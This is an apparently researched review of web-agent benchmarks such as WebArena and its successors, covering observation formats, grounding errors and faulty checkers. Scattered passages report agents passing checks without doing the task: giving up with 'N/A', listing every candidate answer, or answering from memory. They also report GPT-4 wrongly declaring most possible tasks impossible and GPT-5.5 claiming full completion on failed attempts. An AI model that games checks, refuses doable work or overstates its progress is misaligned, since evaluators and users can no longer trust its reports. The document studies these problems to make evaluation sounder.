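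| Agent (2023) | Told that tasks may be impossible | All tasks | Possible tasks | Impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-bison-001 (Google) | Yes | 5.05% | 4.00% | 27.78% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 8.75% | 6.44% | 58.33% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 6.16% | 6.06% | 8.33% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 11.70% | 8.63% | 77.78% |
| GPT-4 | No | 14.41% | 13.02% | 44.44% |
| Students | Yes | 78.24% | 77.30% | 100% |

All the models in the table reasoned in text before each action. Without that reasoning, GPT-3.5's score fell from 8.75% to 6.41%. GPT-3.5 scored about the same with randomness in its output turned off (6.28%) as with it on (6.16%).

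The students attempted one task from each of 170 templates, while the models attempted all 812 tasks, so templates with many variants count for more in the models' scores. The students did somewhat worse on questions (74.68%) than on the other tasks (81.32%). Half of their failures came from misreading the task or leaving something out, and more patience would have prevented many of these. Orit Shahnovsky and Rotem Dror completed 794 of the 812 tasks by hand for *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*. They were recording reference solutions and could take their time, but their result suggests that the students' 78% is well below what a careful person can do.

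Zhou and colleagues thought the models lacked "active exploration" and the ability to recover from failures. They suspected the cause was training on conversations, where a model responds to what is in front of it and small differences in wording rarely matter. On a website, such an agent takes the first relevant item it sees and overlooks details. This explanation is hard to place in the dispute over grounding and planning, because not looking further is a strategic error that looks like a misreading of the page.

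### The impossible tasks

Some WebArena tasks have no solution because the site lacks the necessary information or function, or because the user lacks permission. One such task is to find the shop's contact number, which the shop doesn't display. The agent should answer "N/A" or something equivalent. Zhou and colleagues included these tasks to see whether agents would invent an answer. The published rates imply that 36 tasks are impossible and 776 are possible.

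Zhou and colleagues included the sentence about answering "N/A" in their prompt to make the models aware of impossible tasks, but it led GPT-4 to label 54.9% of the possible tasks (more than 420) as impossible.

Deleting the sentence raised GPT-4's successes on possible tasks from 67 to 101 and lowered its successes on impossible ones from 28 to 16, a net gain of 22 tasks. GPT-3.5 fell from 50 to 47 on possible tasks and from 21 to 3 on impossible ones, a net loss of 21.

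The students read largely the same guidelines, including that sentence, but it hurt their results much less. They solved 77.30% of the possible tasks, so they wrongly gave up on at most about 23%. They also got every impossible task right, but this is weak evidence because the percentages imply that their sample contained only seven.

An agent can also earn credit by giving up. Answering "N/A" to every task would score about 4.4%, close to text-bison-001's 5.05%. ServiceNow's *Handling of Unachievable Tasks* notes that the original checker could give credit for "N/A" after very little exploration. The revised edition requires the agent to name the specific reason for the failure.

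### WebArena-Lite and other subsets

Running all 812 tasks is slow and expensive, so researchers often use fewer. *VisualAgentBench* (2024) introduced WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks. The benchmark's creators picked representative tasks, corrected 30 faulty checks by hand, adapted the set for agents that work from screenshots, and removed every task that spans more than one website. They also released 1,186 training examples, which they generated by using programs to solve tasks from about 40 prototypes.

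WebArena-Lite leaves out the cross-site tasks, which most resemble the museum route. At least one strong agent, *ColorBrowserAgent*, scored nearly the same on both sets, with 72.6% on WebArena-Lite and 71.2% on the full set. WebArena-Lite's corrected checks could also have raised the agent's score on it, so the effect of leaving out those tasks is hard to separate from the effect of the corrections.

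Another common subset has 381 tasks and comes from BrowserGym, a toolkit for running web-agent benchmarks. *LineRetriever* (2025) uses it so that untrained agents can be compared with models trained on some of the other tasks. A percentage labelled "WebArena" may therefore be based on 165, 381 or 812 tasks.

### VisualWebArena

An agent usually needs only text to do WebArena's tasks. *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) introduces 910 new tasks that require the agent to look at pictures, such as adding something like the shirt a man is wearing in a photo to the user's wish list. About a quarter of the tasks include one or more images in the instruction.

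The tasks come from 314 templates and use WebArena's shop and forum, plus a new classified ads site with 65,955 listings. The agent's actions are almost the same as in WebArena, but the checker has some new tools. One uses an image-reading model to answer questions about a product picture, such as "Is this shirt green?". Another measures how similar an image on the site is to a reference image. A third, the must-exclude check, fails an answer that contains forbidden text.

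Of the 910 tasks, 46 are impossible, a similar share to WebArena's. For these, the agent has to explain why the task can't be done, as "N/A" alone is no longer enough. A language model then compares the agent's reason with a reference.

The best agent in the original experiments used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and succeeded on 16.4% of tasks. GPT-4 given only the text of the page succeeded on 7.25%. Seven college students succeeded on 88.7% of a sample of 230 tasks. Some gave up after searching for an image for five to ten minutes, and others didn't check every product before deciding which was the cheapest. Koh and colleagues noted that a strong agent ought to do better than people on tasks like these, since it can keep searching until its step budget runs out.

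*The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* sets stricter rules for leftover changes to the WebArena sites. Researchers must restore the sites before testing each new agent, and some tasks need a separate reset.

### WebArena-Pro

Kerboua and colleagues released WebArena-Pro in November 2026. It replaces the original sites with 20 self-hosted applications modelled on services such as Slack, Figma and Airbnb. Each of its 300 tasks has its own template, and the software resets the applications before every task. In 79 of the tasks, the agent needs information from audio or video, such as whether a cyclist filmed a clip from a first-person point of view.

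The checker breaks each task into several criteria, some about the agent's steps and some about the result, and an attempt succeeds only if it meets all of them. The two best systems, Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, both scored 62.3%.

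## How an agent reads a page and acts on it

When an agent tries to add the fax machine from WebArena's instructions to the cart, its harness first turns the shop's page into an observation that the model can read. The model replies, and the harness turns the reply into a click. The model then has to judge from the next observation whether the click had any effect. An error at any of these steps can ruin the attempt, and the final score doesn't show where the error happened.

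### One product, three observations

Here is some invented page code for the fax machine, much tidier than a real shop's:

```
<div class="product-item" id="item-88">
  <img src="/media/fax640.jpg" alt="">
  <a href="/hp-640-fax.html">HP 640 Fax Machine</a>
  <span class="price">$279.49</span>
  <button class="tocart" style="z-index:1">Add to Cart</button>
  <button class="towishlist" aria-label="Save to wish list"></button>
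</div>
```

This is an accessibility tree for the same product, in the format that Zhou and colleagues used:

```
[1744] link 'HP 640 Fax Machine'
[1749] StaticText '$279.49'
[1757] button 'Add to Cart'
[1760] button 'Save to wish list'
```

The third form, set-of-marks, is a screenshot on which a script has drawn a numbered box around everything that a user can click or type into. It would look roughly like this:

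```
+---------------------------------+
|      (photo of the machine)     |
|  +1---------------------+       |
|  | HP 640 Fax Machine   |       |
|  +----------------------+       |
|    $279.49                      |
|  +2--------------+  +3----+     |
|  |  Add to Cart  |  |  ♥  |     |
|  +---------------+  +-----+     |
+---------------------------------+
```

The price has no number because clicking it does nothing. In Koh and colleagues' agent for VisualWebArena, the model received the marked picture and a text list of the marks, then chose a mark by its number.

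Page code doesn't show the model the finished page. The photo appears only as a file name. If two items overlap, the model has to work out from styling rules, such as "z-index" in the example, which one is on top.

The accessibility tree leaves out the photo, the link's address, the class names and the position of every element. Koh and colleagues found that on pages with many small pictures packed close together, it often doesn't contain enough information to tell neighbouring elements apart. It also depends on the site's developers, and *WEBSERV* (2025), a paper on building websites for training agents, treats this dependence as a limit on how well the format carries over to new sites. If the developer had left the label off the heart button, the tree would have a button with no name, although the class name "towishlist" in the page code would still show its purpose.

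A marked screenshot leaves out anything outside the browser window and the options inside closed menus. The model also has to read text from pixels, which may lower its success rate. GPT-4V with marks succeeded on 13.4% of the VisualWebArena tasks that involved reading text in images and on 16.9% of the others.

GPT-4V scored 16.4% overall on VisualWebArena with marks and 15.05% with an accessibility tree and a plain screenshot, a difference of 12 tasks out of 910. The gain came from the forum and the classified ads, which have many pictures. Marks made almost no difference in the shop. They didn't help the weaker models that Koh and colleagues tested, and Gemini-Pro did slightly worse with them.

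### Size and noise

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Much of the recent evidence on page size comes from WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in ServiceNow's software, such as filtering a list or ordering equipment. The code for each of its pages is between 40,000 and 500,000 tokens long.

Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Read More, Think More*, ran 15 model configurations on 330 WorkArena tasks with a limit of 15 steps. GPT-5.1 used an average of 56,653 input tokens per step with page code, 6,720 with the accessibility tree, and 7,446 with the tree and a screenshot. Trees can be much larger, and Gaur and Lane (2026), in *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents*, put a raw tree at 20,000 to 80,000 tokens. They also note that a single observation in the BrowserGym toolkit, which combines the tree, the page code and a screenshot,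 routinely exceeds 20,000 tokens.

Most of the text an agent reads on a page is irrelevant to its next action, and some of it is misleading. The same label can appear both as a link and as plain text, and clicking the plain text may do nothing. A results page may have an identical "Add to Cart" button under every product, so a model has to use the surrounding lines to match each button to its product. Long observations also make some models more likely to refer to elements that don't exist.

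The usual remedy has been to give the model less to read. Results from Enomoto and colleagues suggest that this helps weak models but hurts strong ones.

| Model | Reasoning setting | Tree | Page code | Tree and screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | High | 55.8% | 73.3% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | Low | 49.1% | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 52.4% | 67.0% | 53.6% |
| o3-mini | High | 39.7% | 32.1% | – |
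| gpt-oss-120b | High | 46.7% | 38.8% | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | High | 46.4% | 27.6% | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B | – | 18.2% | 3.6% | – |

GPT-5.1 gained twice as much from page code when it reasoned for longer. The tree used indentation and the page code used tags, so Enomoto and colleagues repeated the test for four models with both forms in both layouts. Page code still helped the two stronger models and hurt the two weaker ones.

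The advantage is uneven across tasks. For GPT-5.1 at the high setting, filtering lists accounted for 8.8 of the 17.5 points gained and sorting lists for another 6.7, while filling in forms got slightly worse. The page code in this experiment included extra layout information, such as which element is on top of which, so ordinary HTML might not have helped as much.

### From an intention to a click

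Once the model has read the page correctly and chosen to add the fax machine to the cart, it can specify that action to the harness in three ways.

An agent can **name the element** it wants to act on, as in WebShop. The harness then looks for a control with that name. This fails if the model paraphrases the label or makes one up, or if several controls have the same name.

Most WebArena agents select an element on the page by choosing its number. Zhou and colleagues point out that this turns the action into a choice from a list, so the harness doesn't have to interpret anything. In *EntWorld* (2026), a benchmark built on business software, the harness looks up the chosen element's position on the screen and clicks there.

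The numbers are arbitrary, however, so a model that means to choose 1757 and writes 1775 may hit an unrelated link or an element that doesn't exist. GPT-4V makes this kind of error when it describes the right button but chooses the wrong box. Numbers can also go out of date when the page changes, so copying one from an earlier observation is risky.

The third way is to **give screen coordinates**. This works on anything visible, including a map or a drawing whose parts have no entries in the accessibility tree. But a click that is slightly off may land on the heart icon instead of "Add to Cart", or on empty space, where it causes no error.

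Koh and colleagues had models select page elements by number in VisualWebArena because many leading models of the time had not been explicitly trained to point to exact positions on a screen. Ning and colleagues describe two ways around this limitation. SeeClick trains a model to locate elements in screenshots before it learns to act on them. OmniParser uses specialised models to convert the screenshot into a list of labelled regions for the main model to work from.

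A browser can also refuse an action. Enomoto and colleagues sorted the refusals they saw into types:

| What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented element | The model clicks a number that isn't on the page |
| Hidden or disabled element | The button exists, but the site hasn't made it available yet |
| Wrong type of element | The model tries to type into a link |
| Missing option | The model selects a menu entry that doesn't exist |
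| Covered element | A pop-up is on top of the button and intercepts the click |
| Malformed command | The model gives the scroll action an invalid argument |

Switching from the tree to page code reduced the number of refused actions for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and increased it for gpt-oss-20b. Much of the difference came from invented elements, which became far more common with gpt-oss-20b but hardly changed with GPT-5.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash invented many more elements with a small reasoning budget, but not with a large one. All the models clicked on covered elements less often, probably because the page code showed what was on top.

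Enomoto and colleagues call these refusals grounding errors, but the count leaves out the main grounding error, which is choosing a valid but wrong element. For example, the browser accepts a click on "Add to Cart" under the wrong product. Fewer refusals therefore don't prove that a model is better at choosing the right element.

Some harnesses prevent refused actions by leaving impossible ones off the list of options. *WebOperator* (2025), a system that lets an agent explore several courses of action, offers "scroll" only on pages that are long enough and "select option" only on pages with a menu. This doesn't help a model that picks the wrong product.

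### Noticing what the click did

An agent gets an error message if its action is refused, but if an accepted action changes nothing, or changes the wrong thing, the agent has to find this out from the next observation. The original WebArena agents, including the one that kept typing "DMV area", had no record of earlier pages, so they couldn't compare the page before a click with the page after it.

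Enomoto and colleagues tested whether a record of earlier pages helps by giving models the accessibility trees from previous steps. With the last four trees, GPT-5.1 at the high setting went from 55.8% to 58.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with a small reasoning budget went from 28.5% to 39.4%. They also tried showing only what had changed at each step. For GPT-5.1, nine steps of changes gave the same 58.8% as nine full trees, but used 13,670 input tokens per step instead of 39,011.

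These gains can't all come from noticing the effects of actions, because earlier pages also contain facts that the agent needs later, such as the walking time in the Logan airport task. But a list of changes makes it much easier to see that a click did nothing.

Some effects are hard to notice even with a good record. Gaur and Lane give the example of an agent that selects "Software" on a form when the task called for "Hardware". The browser accepts the choice and the page looks normal. A validation message may also appear inside an existing element. On some sites, the value displayed in a field can differ from the stored value, so even checking the field doesn't confirm that the site stored the right one.

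Gaur and Lane also describe an imaginary agent shopping for wireless headphones under $200. A cookie banner covers "Add to Cart". The agent accepts the cookies, misreads the changed page, and believes that it has added the headphones. When it finds the cart empty, it starts a new search instead of going back, and begins to check out a pair of wired headphones for $350. The example shows how an agent that chose the right product can still buy the wrong one if it doesn't notice that an action failed.

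### AgentOccam

In *AgentOccam*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) kept the language model, GPT-4-Turbo, fixed and changed what it read and which actions it could take. They tested on all 812 WebArena tasks and corrected some faulty scoring checks for every agent they ran themselves. They started from a reproduction of the original WebArena agent, which scored 16.5%, and added five changes one at a time.

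AgentOccam reduced the number of actions available to the agent. It removed those for managing tabs, hovering, pressing key combinations and doing nothing, along with most ways of going directly to a web address. It also made choosing from a drop-down menu a single click. It added actions for taking notes and for returning to the home page in tasks that span several sites.

Yang and colleagues removed scrolling and gave the agent the whole page at once, because they had noticed that agents scrolled aimlessly when they didn't know what to do.

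They simplified the page text by merging link and plain-text entries that had the same label, such as "My Account". They also converted tables and lists to a compact text format, which removed many repeated words like "gridcell".

With **selected memory**, the agent lists the elements that matter for the task at each step, and the harness keeps only these and their neighbours in a record of past pages. In one example, the agent has to find the email address of Stanford's dean of engineering. It lists the search box and the search button on Google's home page, so the record shows the search form without links such as Gmail and Privacy. The record also omits the element numbers, so the agent can't reuse an old number.

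The agent can plan by adding a sub-goal with "branch" or abandoning one with "prune". Starting a new sub-goal also hides the steps that belonged to earlier ones.

| Version | Success rate | Page tokens per step | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original WebArena agent | 16.5% | 2,210 | 6.2 |
| Fewer actions | 25.9% | 1,652 | 13.3 |
| Also no scrolling | 31.7% | 3,376 | 12.7 |
| Also simpler page text | 37.1% | 2,891 | 12.0 |
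| Also selected memory | 38.2% | 3,051 | 8.6 |
| Also planning actions | 43.1% | 2,931 | 9.0 |

The first four changes account for 21.7 of the 26.6 points gained, so changing the interface alone more than doubled GPT-4-Turbo's success rate. Removing actions produced the largest single gain. The original agent spent about an eighth of its actions on jumping to web addresses, which Yang and colleagues think it did badly because it couldn't remember which address led to which page. With a shorter list of actions, the agent clicked three times as often and explored for twice as many steps.

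Removing the scroll action doubled the text per step, yet the success rate rose by 5.8 points. Seeing the whole page seems to have helped this model more than keeping the text short, at least with observations of a few thousand tokens, which are far smaller than WorkArena's.

Selected memory barely changed the success rate, but the agent needed far fewer steps. It also ended 801 of its 812 attempts itself, up from 571 before the change. An agent that can see what it has already tried is less likely to repeat the same steps, though it can still stop with a wrong answer.

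AgentOccam tests planning actions as well as formats. The planning actions added 4.9 points, or about 40 tasks. The agent used "branch" 34 times and "prune" 47 times across the benchmark, mostly to give up on a failed approach and try another. With so few uses, some of the gain may have come from something else, such as the extra prompt instructions or chance.

The changes were cumulative, so the gain from each depends on the order in which Yang and colleagues made them. Simplifying the page text raised the overall score but lowered the score on GitLab tasks from 35.0% to 26.7%. The format changes did not improve the score on the 48 tasks that involve several sites, which are the tasks most like planning a route between museums. The final agent scored 14.6% on them, slightly below the original agent's 16.7%.

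The same sequence of changes also raised Gemini 1.5 Flash from 11.6% to 33.7% on a sample of 190 WebArena tasks. When both agents used the same model, AgentOccam beat SteP, an agent with 14 human-written strategies for WebArena, which scored 33.3%. Adding SteP's strategies to AgentOccam lowered its score to 41.1%. One strategy was to open the alphabetical list of forums, and on one task the agent kept leaving the correct forum to look for that list.

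AgentOccam's advantage was smaller outside WebArena. On 129 WebVoyager tasks with fixed answers, it scored 54.3% against 51.9% for its rival Agent-E, a difference of about three tasks.

### Trimming observations in 2026

AgentOccam shortened pages with fixed rules, and later work has tried to keep only the parts that matter for the task. In *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) first measured how little information they had to delete to make an agent fail. They took successful attempts on 33 WorkArena tasks, deleted pieces of information such as a button's text or a field's value from the page code at one step, and let the agent continue. The smallest deletion that made the agent fail averaged 1.93 pieces, and in 80% of cases it was a single piece. The average input was 71,000 tokens.

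An agent may need twenty pieces of information from a page, and losing any one of them would cause a failure. A trimming method can safely remove most of the page, but it has to keep the few small items the agent needs.

The important items on a page differ between sites. On WebLinx, a benchmark of recorded browsing steps, a trimmer that removed all visible text would lose something essential in 59.5% of the test cases. On WorkArena the figure was 30.5%, and field values and the developers' internal labels for elements mattered more. A method that searches for words from the task can therefore miss a button whose text shares no words with the task.

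Trimming also takes time. In a comparison that used Qwen3.5-122B as the agent's model, one WorkArena step took 65.7 seconds without trimming. FocusAgent, which uses a language model to select the relevant parts of a page, took 106 seconds per page for the selection alone. The comparison is a little unfair to FocusAgent because it was designed for accessibility trees, which are much shorter than the page code in this test.

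The best method was a small program that an automated search had optimised for each benchmark. It runs in a tenth of a second and keeps about a fifth of the page. With it, a WorkArena step took 30.2 seconds, 2.2 times faster than before, and the agent kept 84% of its original success rate. On WebLinx, steps were 3.1 times faster and the agent kept 89%.

Gaur and Lane question a habit that all of these methods share, which is to read the page again after every action. Under their proposal, Signal-Driven Observation, the main model never reads a full page. A separate model call does, and returns a short list of the relevant elements. The main model then plans several actions in a row, and a simple program watches the browser while it carries them out. The program asks for a new reading only after one of four signals:

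- the browser moves to a new address
- a new interactive element appears, such as a menu or a dialog
- an action fails
- the page changes by itself, for example because a cookie banner pops up

In the headphones example, the home page has about 1,200 elements, and the reading call returns only the search box. The results page lists 48 products, and the call returns the six that meet the conditions. The agent completes the purchase in 12 actions and reads a page six times. At 20,000 tokens per reading, that would be 120,000 tokens of page text, instead of 240,000 with a reading for every action, and almost none of the text would reach the main model.

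These figures come from an imagined run, and Gaur and Lane have done no experiments, so nobody knows whether the method raises success rates. Their argument depends on the claim that irrelevant page text builds up in the model's input until the model repeats itself or loses track of the task, a problem they call observation over-ingestion. The ordinary agent in their example keeps every earlier page in full. Many real agents don't, including the original WebArena agents and AgentOccam, which keeps only selected elements.

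Two other results count against the argument. Gaur and Lane say that the problem doesn't depend on how capable the model is, but GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better on WorkArena with page code than with the much shorter tree. Gaur and Lane acknowledge this tension. They also cite AgentFold, a system for condensing an agent's history, whose developers found that about 20% of long tasks reached a 100-turn limit even though the input was only around 7,000 tokens. This supports their view that input length isn't the main problem, but it also suggests that agents can get lost even when they don't have much page text to read.

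Gaur and Lane discuss a further weakness of their proposal. The reading call has to select the relevant content before it is clear what the main model will need. This is easy for a form with fixed fields, but much harder for a request like "find a good anniversary gift under $100". If a price changes without triggering a signal, the agent will keep using the old price.

### Ten steps in a row

Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose that a task takes $n$ steps, that each step succeeds with probability $p$ independently of the others, and that a single failure ruins the attempt. The chance of success is then

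$$P = p^n$$

At 95% reliability per step, a ten-step task succeeds with probability $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. At 99%, the figure is $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |

A modest improvement in element grounding could therefore have a large effect on a benchmark score. Reducing errors from one step in twenty to one in a hundred would cut the failure rate on ten-step tasks from 40% to 10%.

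Real runs don't follow the formula closely. Before Yang and colleagues added selected memory to AgentOccam, the agent averaged 12.0 steps and succeeded on 37.1% of tasks, which would imply a reliability of about 92% per step. At that reliability, shortening the average attempt to 8.6 steps should have raised the success rate to about 49%, but it rose only to 38.2%. Many of the steps saved were probably repetitions in attempts that were going to fail anyway. Success also rose when the shorter list of actions made attempts twice as long, because the extra steps gave the agent more chances to find what it needed.

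One reason for the mismatch is that agents can recover from errors. In one WebArena task, AgentOccam failed to find the national park nearest to Boston with its first search, so it branched to a different search strategy. In another, the "Create project" button on GitLab failed several times, and the agent pruned that plan and looked for another method. If an agent gets 95% of steps right and notices and repairs half of its errors, its effective reliability is 97.5% per step, and its chance of finishing ten steps rises from 60% to about 78%. But each repair uses some of the step budget, and some actions, such as placing an order, are hard to undo.

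Errors also aren't independent. An agent that misunderstands a site tends to keep failing on it and to do well on others. Suppose an agent gets every step right on half of its ten-step tasks and 90% of steps right on the other half. Its average reliability is still 95% per step, but it completes about 67% of the tasks, compared with 60% if errors were independent. The rate is higher because the errors are concentrated in tasks that it would probably fail anyway.

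Dependence between steps can also hurt the agent's performance. When AgentOccam had to choose a forum for a post, it often settled quickly on a poor one and got stuck there, which spoiled every later step. Yang and colleagues had the agent propose several actions at each step and used a second model to pick the best one. This raised the success rate from 43.1% to 45.7%, partly because the agent now searched the forums properly before writing.

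## When the checker gets the verdict wrong

Yang and colleagues had to correct some of WebArena's checks before they could measure AgentOccam. A checker can fail an attempt that did what the user asked, or pass one that didn't. Both errors matter for the dispute over grounding and planning, because researchers usually look for an agent's weaknesses in the attempts marked as failures. Some of those attempts weren't failures, and any failure that was wrongly passed is left out.

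### Correct attempts that fail

Many false negatives come from the format of an answer. Miyai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), who built WebChoreArena, a harder set of tasks on WebArena's websites, found that some WebArena tasks require an exact match without telling the agent to return only the answer, so a few extra words make a correct answer fail. The model that grades fuzzy-match tasks can also reject a correct answer over a superficial difference in format.

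Unclear task wording causes similar trouble. Task 10 asks for the "full address" of every US international airport within a 60 km drive of Niagara Falls. Agents included different details, and one gave Buffalo-Niagara's street, town, county, state, postcode and country. ServiceNow uses this reply as an example of an answer that is hard to score consistently. But the reply was also incomplete, because the corrected reference answer lists a second airport.

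Sometimes the reference answer is wrong. One shopping task is to buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20. The reference answer is that this can't be done, because the site can't sort by rating and the category has too many products. Miyai and colleagues describe an agent that bought a product with a 100% rating and scored 0, although giving up at once would have been closer to the expected answer.

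A checker can also fail to recognize a correct solution that its designers didn't foresee. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tests an agent that can act through an API instead of a browser. Some checks in the revised edition of WebArena look for browser traffic, so they don't suit this agent, even if it makes the right change. The researchers kept the revised instructions but went back to checking the returned answer or the final state of the site, which left them with 581 tasks.

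In other cases the website causes the failure. On WebArena's map, "cafe near NYU" works as a search, but "Starbucks near NYU" and "cafe close to NYU" don't. Since April 2025 the map's location search has returned no results for many researchers, so even an agent that does everything right can't answer questions that depend on it.

### Wrong attempts that pass

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a wrong answer that was graded as correct. For a trip from MIT to Harvard to Logan airport, an agent gave 45 minutes for the walk and 8 minutes for the drive, which add up to 53 minutes. The reference answer is 63 minutes, but the model grading the response accepted it. The agent never stated a total, so the grader would have had to add the two times to notice the mismatch.

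Must-include checks ignore extra text, so an agent can pass by listing every possible answer. Zhu and colleagues also found that on impossible tasks, where the reference is "N/A", the grading model accepts an empty reply. They estimate that such faults inflate WebArena scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

An agent can also pass without finishing the task if the original checker tests only the final address. For example, when a task asks for a figure from a report, an agent that opens the report but never gives the figure would pass. The same can happen when an agent runs out of steps while it happens to be on the right page.

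Some agents give the right answer without doing the task. One map task asks for the international airports within a 30 km drive of the Carnegie Art Museum. The map site can't easily search by distance, so agents named the airports from memory and passed. The verdict is correct, but it gives little evidence of whether the agent can use the website. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a separate problem of task validity, meaning that a task should be solvable only by an agent with the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

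### How many WebArena tasks are faulty

Miyai and colleagues ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro in BrowserGym on the 684 WebArena tasks that don't use the map, and found 229 that all three models failed. They reviewed these by hand and judged about 134 to be faulty. In 75 the instruction was ambiguous or the reference was wrong, and in the other 59 the check itself was the problem.

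One review of WebArena found faults in 134 tasks and concluded that scores will get stuck at around 80%. That limit applies to the 684 tasks left after excluding the map tasks, and the 134 faulty tasks are about a fifth of those. They are 58.5% of the tasks reviewed and 16.5% of all 812, although the map tasks surely contain faults too. The 30 checks corrected in WebArena-Lite are also close to a fifth of its tasks.

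The 80% limit is only an estimate. Miyai and colleagues didn't review tasks that at least one model passed, so they would have missed some faults, including every wrong pass. An agent can also sometimes pass a faulty task by guessing the expected format, or by giving up where the reference answer is to give up. An agent that scored well above 80% on the unrepaired tasks might have learned how the checker grades as well as how to use the websites.

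### WebArena Verified

*WebArena Verified*, by Amine El Hattami, Megh Thakkar and two colleagues, is the most thorough repair so far. They audited all 812 tasks and replaced the must-include check and the grading model.

Instead of free text, an agent now has to return a small structured record that gives the kind of task it performed (retrieving information, navigating or changing something), whether it succeeded, and any data it found. An agent that was asked for a figure but only opened the right page no longer passes, because its record doesn't contain the figure.

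The new comparison converts values to a standard form before it tests whether they match. In task 108, the agent has to give the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. In the example from *WebArena Verified*, the agent writes "Jan", "Feb" and "March", and the program converts all three to full lower-case names. It also standardizes dates, currencies, web addresses and coordinates. The instruction now lists the fields to return, so the agent doesn't have to guess what a "full address" is.

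To check where the agent went or what it changed, the program reads a log of the browser's requests to the website. The log contains the address of each request, any form data, and the site's response code. ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation* argues that this is more stable than looking for items on the page, since a new layout doesn't break it. Researchers can also re-score an old run without starting the websites again. But the log can't show whether particular text appeared on the page, and unforeseen routes can again be a problem. One sample check for a product page requires the agent to have come from the search results, so an agent that opened the product from a category menu would fail.

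An agent must now explain why a task is impossible by giving one of five codes, such as "not found" or "permission denied". An agent that guesses at random would be right about one time in five. Always guessing "not found" might do better if that code is the most common.

Some repairs changed what a task tests. One task originally asked for the main criticisms of a product. The new version, described in ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*, asks for the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. A program can check this exactly, but the agent no longer has to decide what counts as a main criticism. Repairs like this make the benchmark more reliable and also more of a test of instruction following.

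*WebArena Verified* reduced false negatives by about 11% on the one baseline agent that El Hattami and colleagues tested. That could mean 11 percentage points or 11% of the original errors, and the reduction might be larger or smaller for another agent. The "Hard" subset had 137 tasks when the researchers first described it and has 258 in the released software, so two scores on "WebArena Verified Hard" may come from different sets of tasks.

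### Rules, model judges and human experts

*AgentRewardBench* (2025) compares automatic verdicts with those of human experts on 351 tasks from five benchmarks, including WebArena and VisualWebArena. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks passed only 55.9% of the attempts that experts considered successful. The checks also passed some attempts that experts considered failures. On WebArena, experts agreed with 79.0% of the passes.

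The rule-based checks underestimated some models' success rates much more than others'. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate was 55.1% when judged by experts and 30.8% under the rules. For Llama 3.3, the figures were 22.4% and 18.4%. Claude therefore led by 33 points in the expert judgments but by only 12 under the rules.

Language models that judge the whole trajectory are more flexible than fixed rules, but no model tested in *AgentRewardBench* was the best judge on every benchmark. Newer judges may be better, and Browserbase's *Building verifiers for computer use agents* reports human-level agreement for the company's own judge.

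### GPT-5.5 on WebArena-Lite

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, October 2026) reviews GPT-5.5's attempts at all 165 tasks. The researchers ran the model in four settings and scored it with the original checker. People then examined every recorded failure, using screenshots, action logs and the state of the website.

All four settings included a memory module. After each action, one model call compares what the action was meant to do with what happened on the page, and another updates notes on facts, progress and obstacles. Two settings also included guide text, which is site knowledge written as a procedure. For a question about the three best-selling products of January 2023, the written steps are to open the bestsellers report, set the period to a month, enter the dates and run the report. GPT-4 skipped this report in 2023.

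| Setting (GPT-5.5) | Step budget | Successes by the checker | Successes after human review | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 15 | 49 (29.70%) | 58 (35.15%) | 9 (5.45 points) |
| Memory and guide text | 15 | 49 (29.70%) | 61 (36.97%) | 12 (7.27 points) |
| Memory | 25 | 43 (26.06%) | 57 (34.55%) | 14 (8.49 points) |
| Memory and guide text | 25 | 51 (30.91%) | 63 (38.18%) | 12 (7.27 points) |

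The reviewers reclassified 47 of the 468 recorded failures as successes, or about 10%. They accepted answers in a different but equivalent format, harmless extra text, and a different order where the task didn't specify one. They didn't accept half-finished forms or claims that appeared only in the agent's notes. In Task 149, which required a sales report for February, the agent entered the dates but never ran the report, so the reviewers kept the failure. In Task 35, the agent correctly worked out that the drive from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport takes about three hours and 24 minutes, but it wrote its final action in an invalid format, and the harness recorded an execution error.

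Gan and colleagues reviewed only the failures, so their corrections could only raise a score. If the checker also passed some wrong answers, as it does elsewhere on WebArena, the net error is smaller than 5.45 to 8.49 points.

Raising the step budget from 15 to 25 made almost no difference. After human review, the agent with memory alone went from 58 successes to 57, and the agent with guide text went from 61 to 63. The checker's own scores were misleading because they showed the memory-only agent losing six tasks with the larger budget. Gan and colleagues warn against comparing the two budgets directly, but nothing in the results suggests that 15 steps held the agent back.

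By its own estimate, the agent completed 23.6% of a task with its first action, another 19.0% with its second, and only 4.2% with its sixth. These estimates aren't reliable, because the agent reported 100% completion in seven failed attempts. The reviewers therefore split each task into sub-goals and checked them against the recorded pages. In 40 failures that used up the budget and had enough evidence to analyse, the agent had reached an average of 56.2% of the sub-goals at its best point, and never all of them.

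Gan and colleagues also classified the 102 attempts that still counted as failures in the best setting, labeling each by the earliest error that seriously hurt the agent's chances.

| Main cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scrolling up and down without learning anything new | 32 | 31.4% |
| Running out of steps before reaching the right page | 13 | 12.7% |
| Answering before finding the evidence | 13 | 12.7% |
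| Invalid command | 9 | 8.8% |
| Form or edit left incomplete, for example not saved | 8 | 7.8% |
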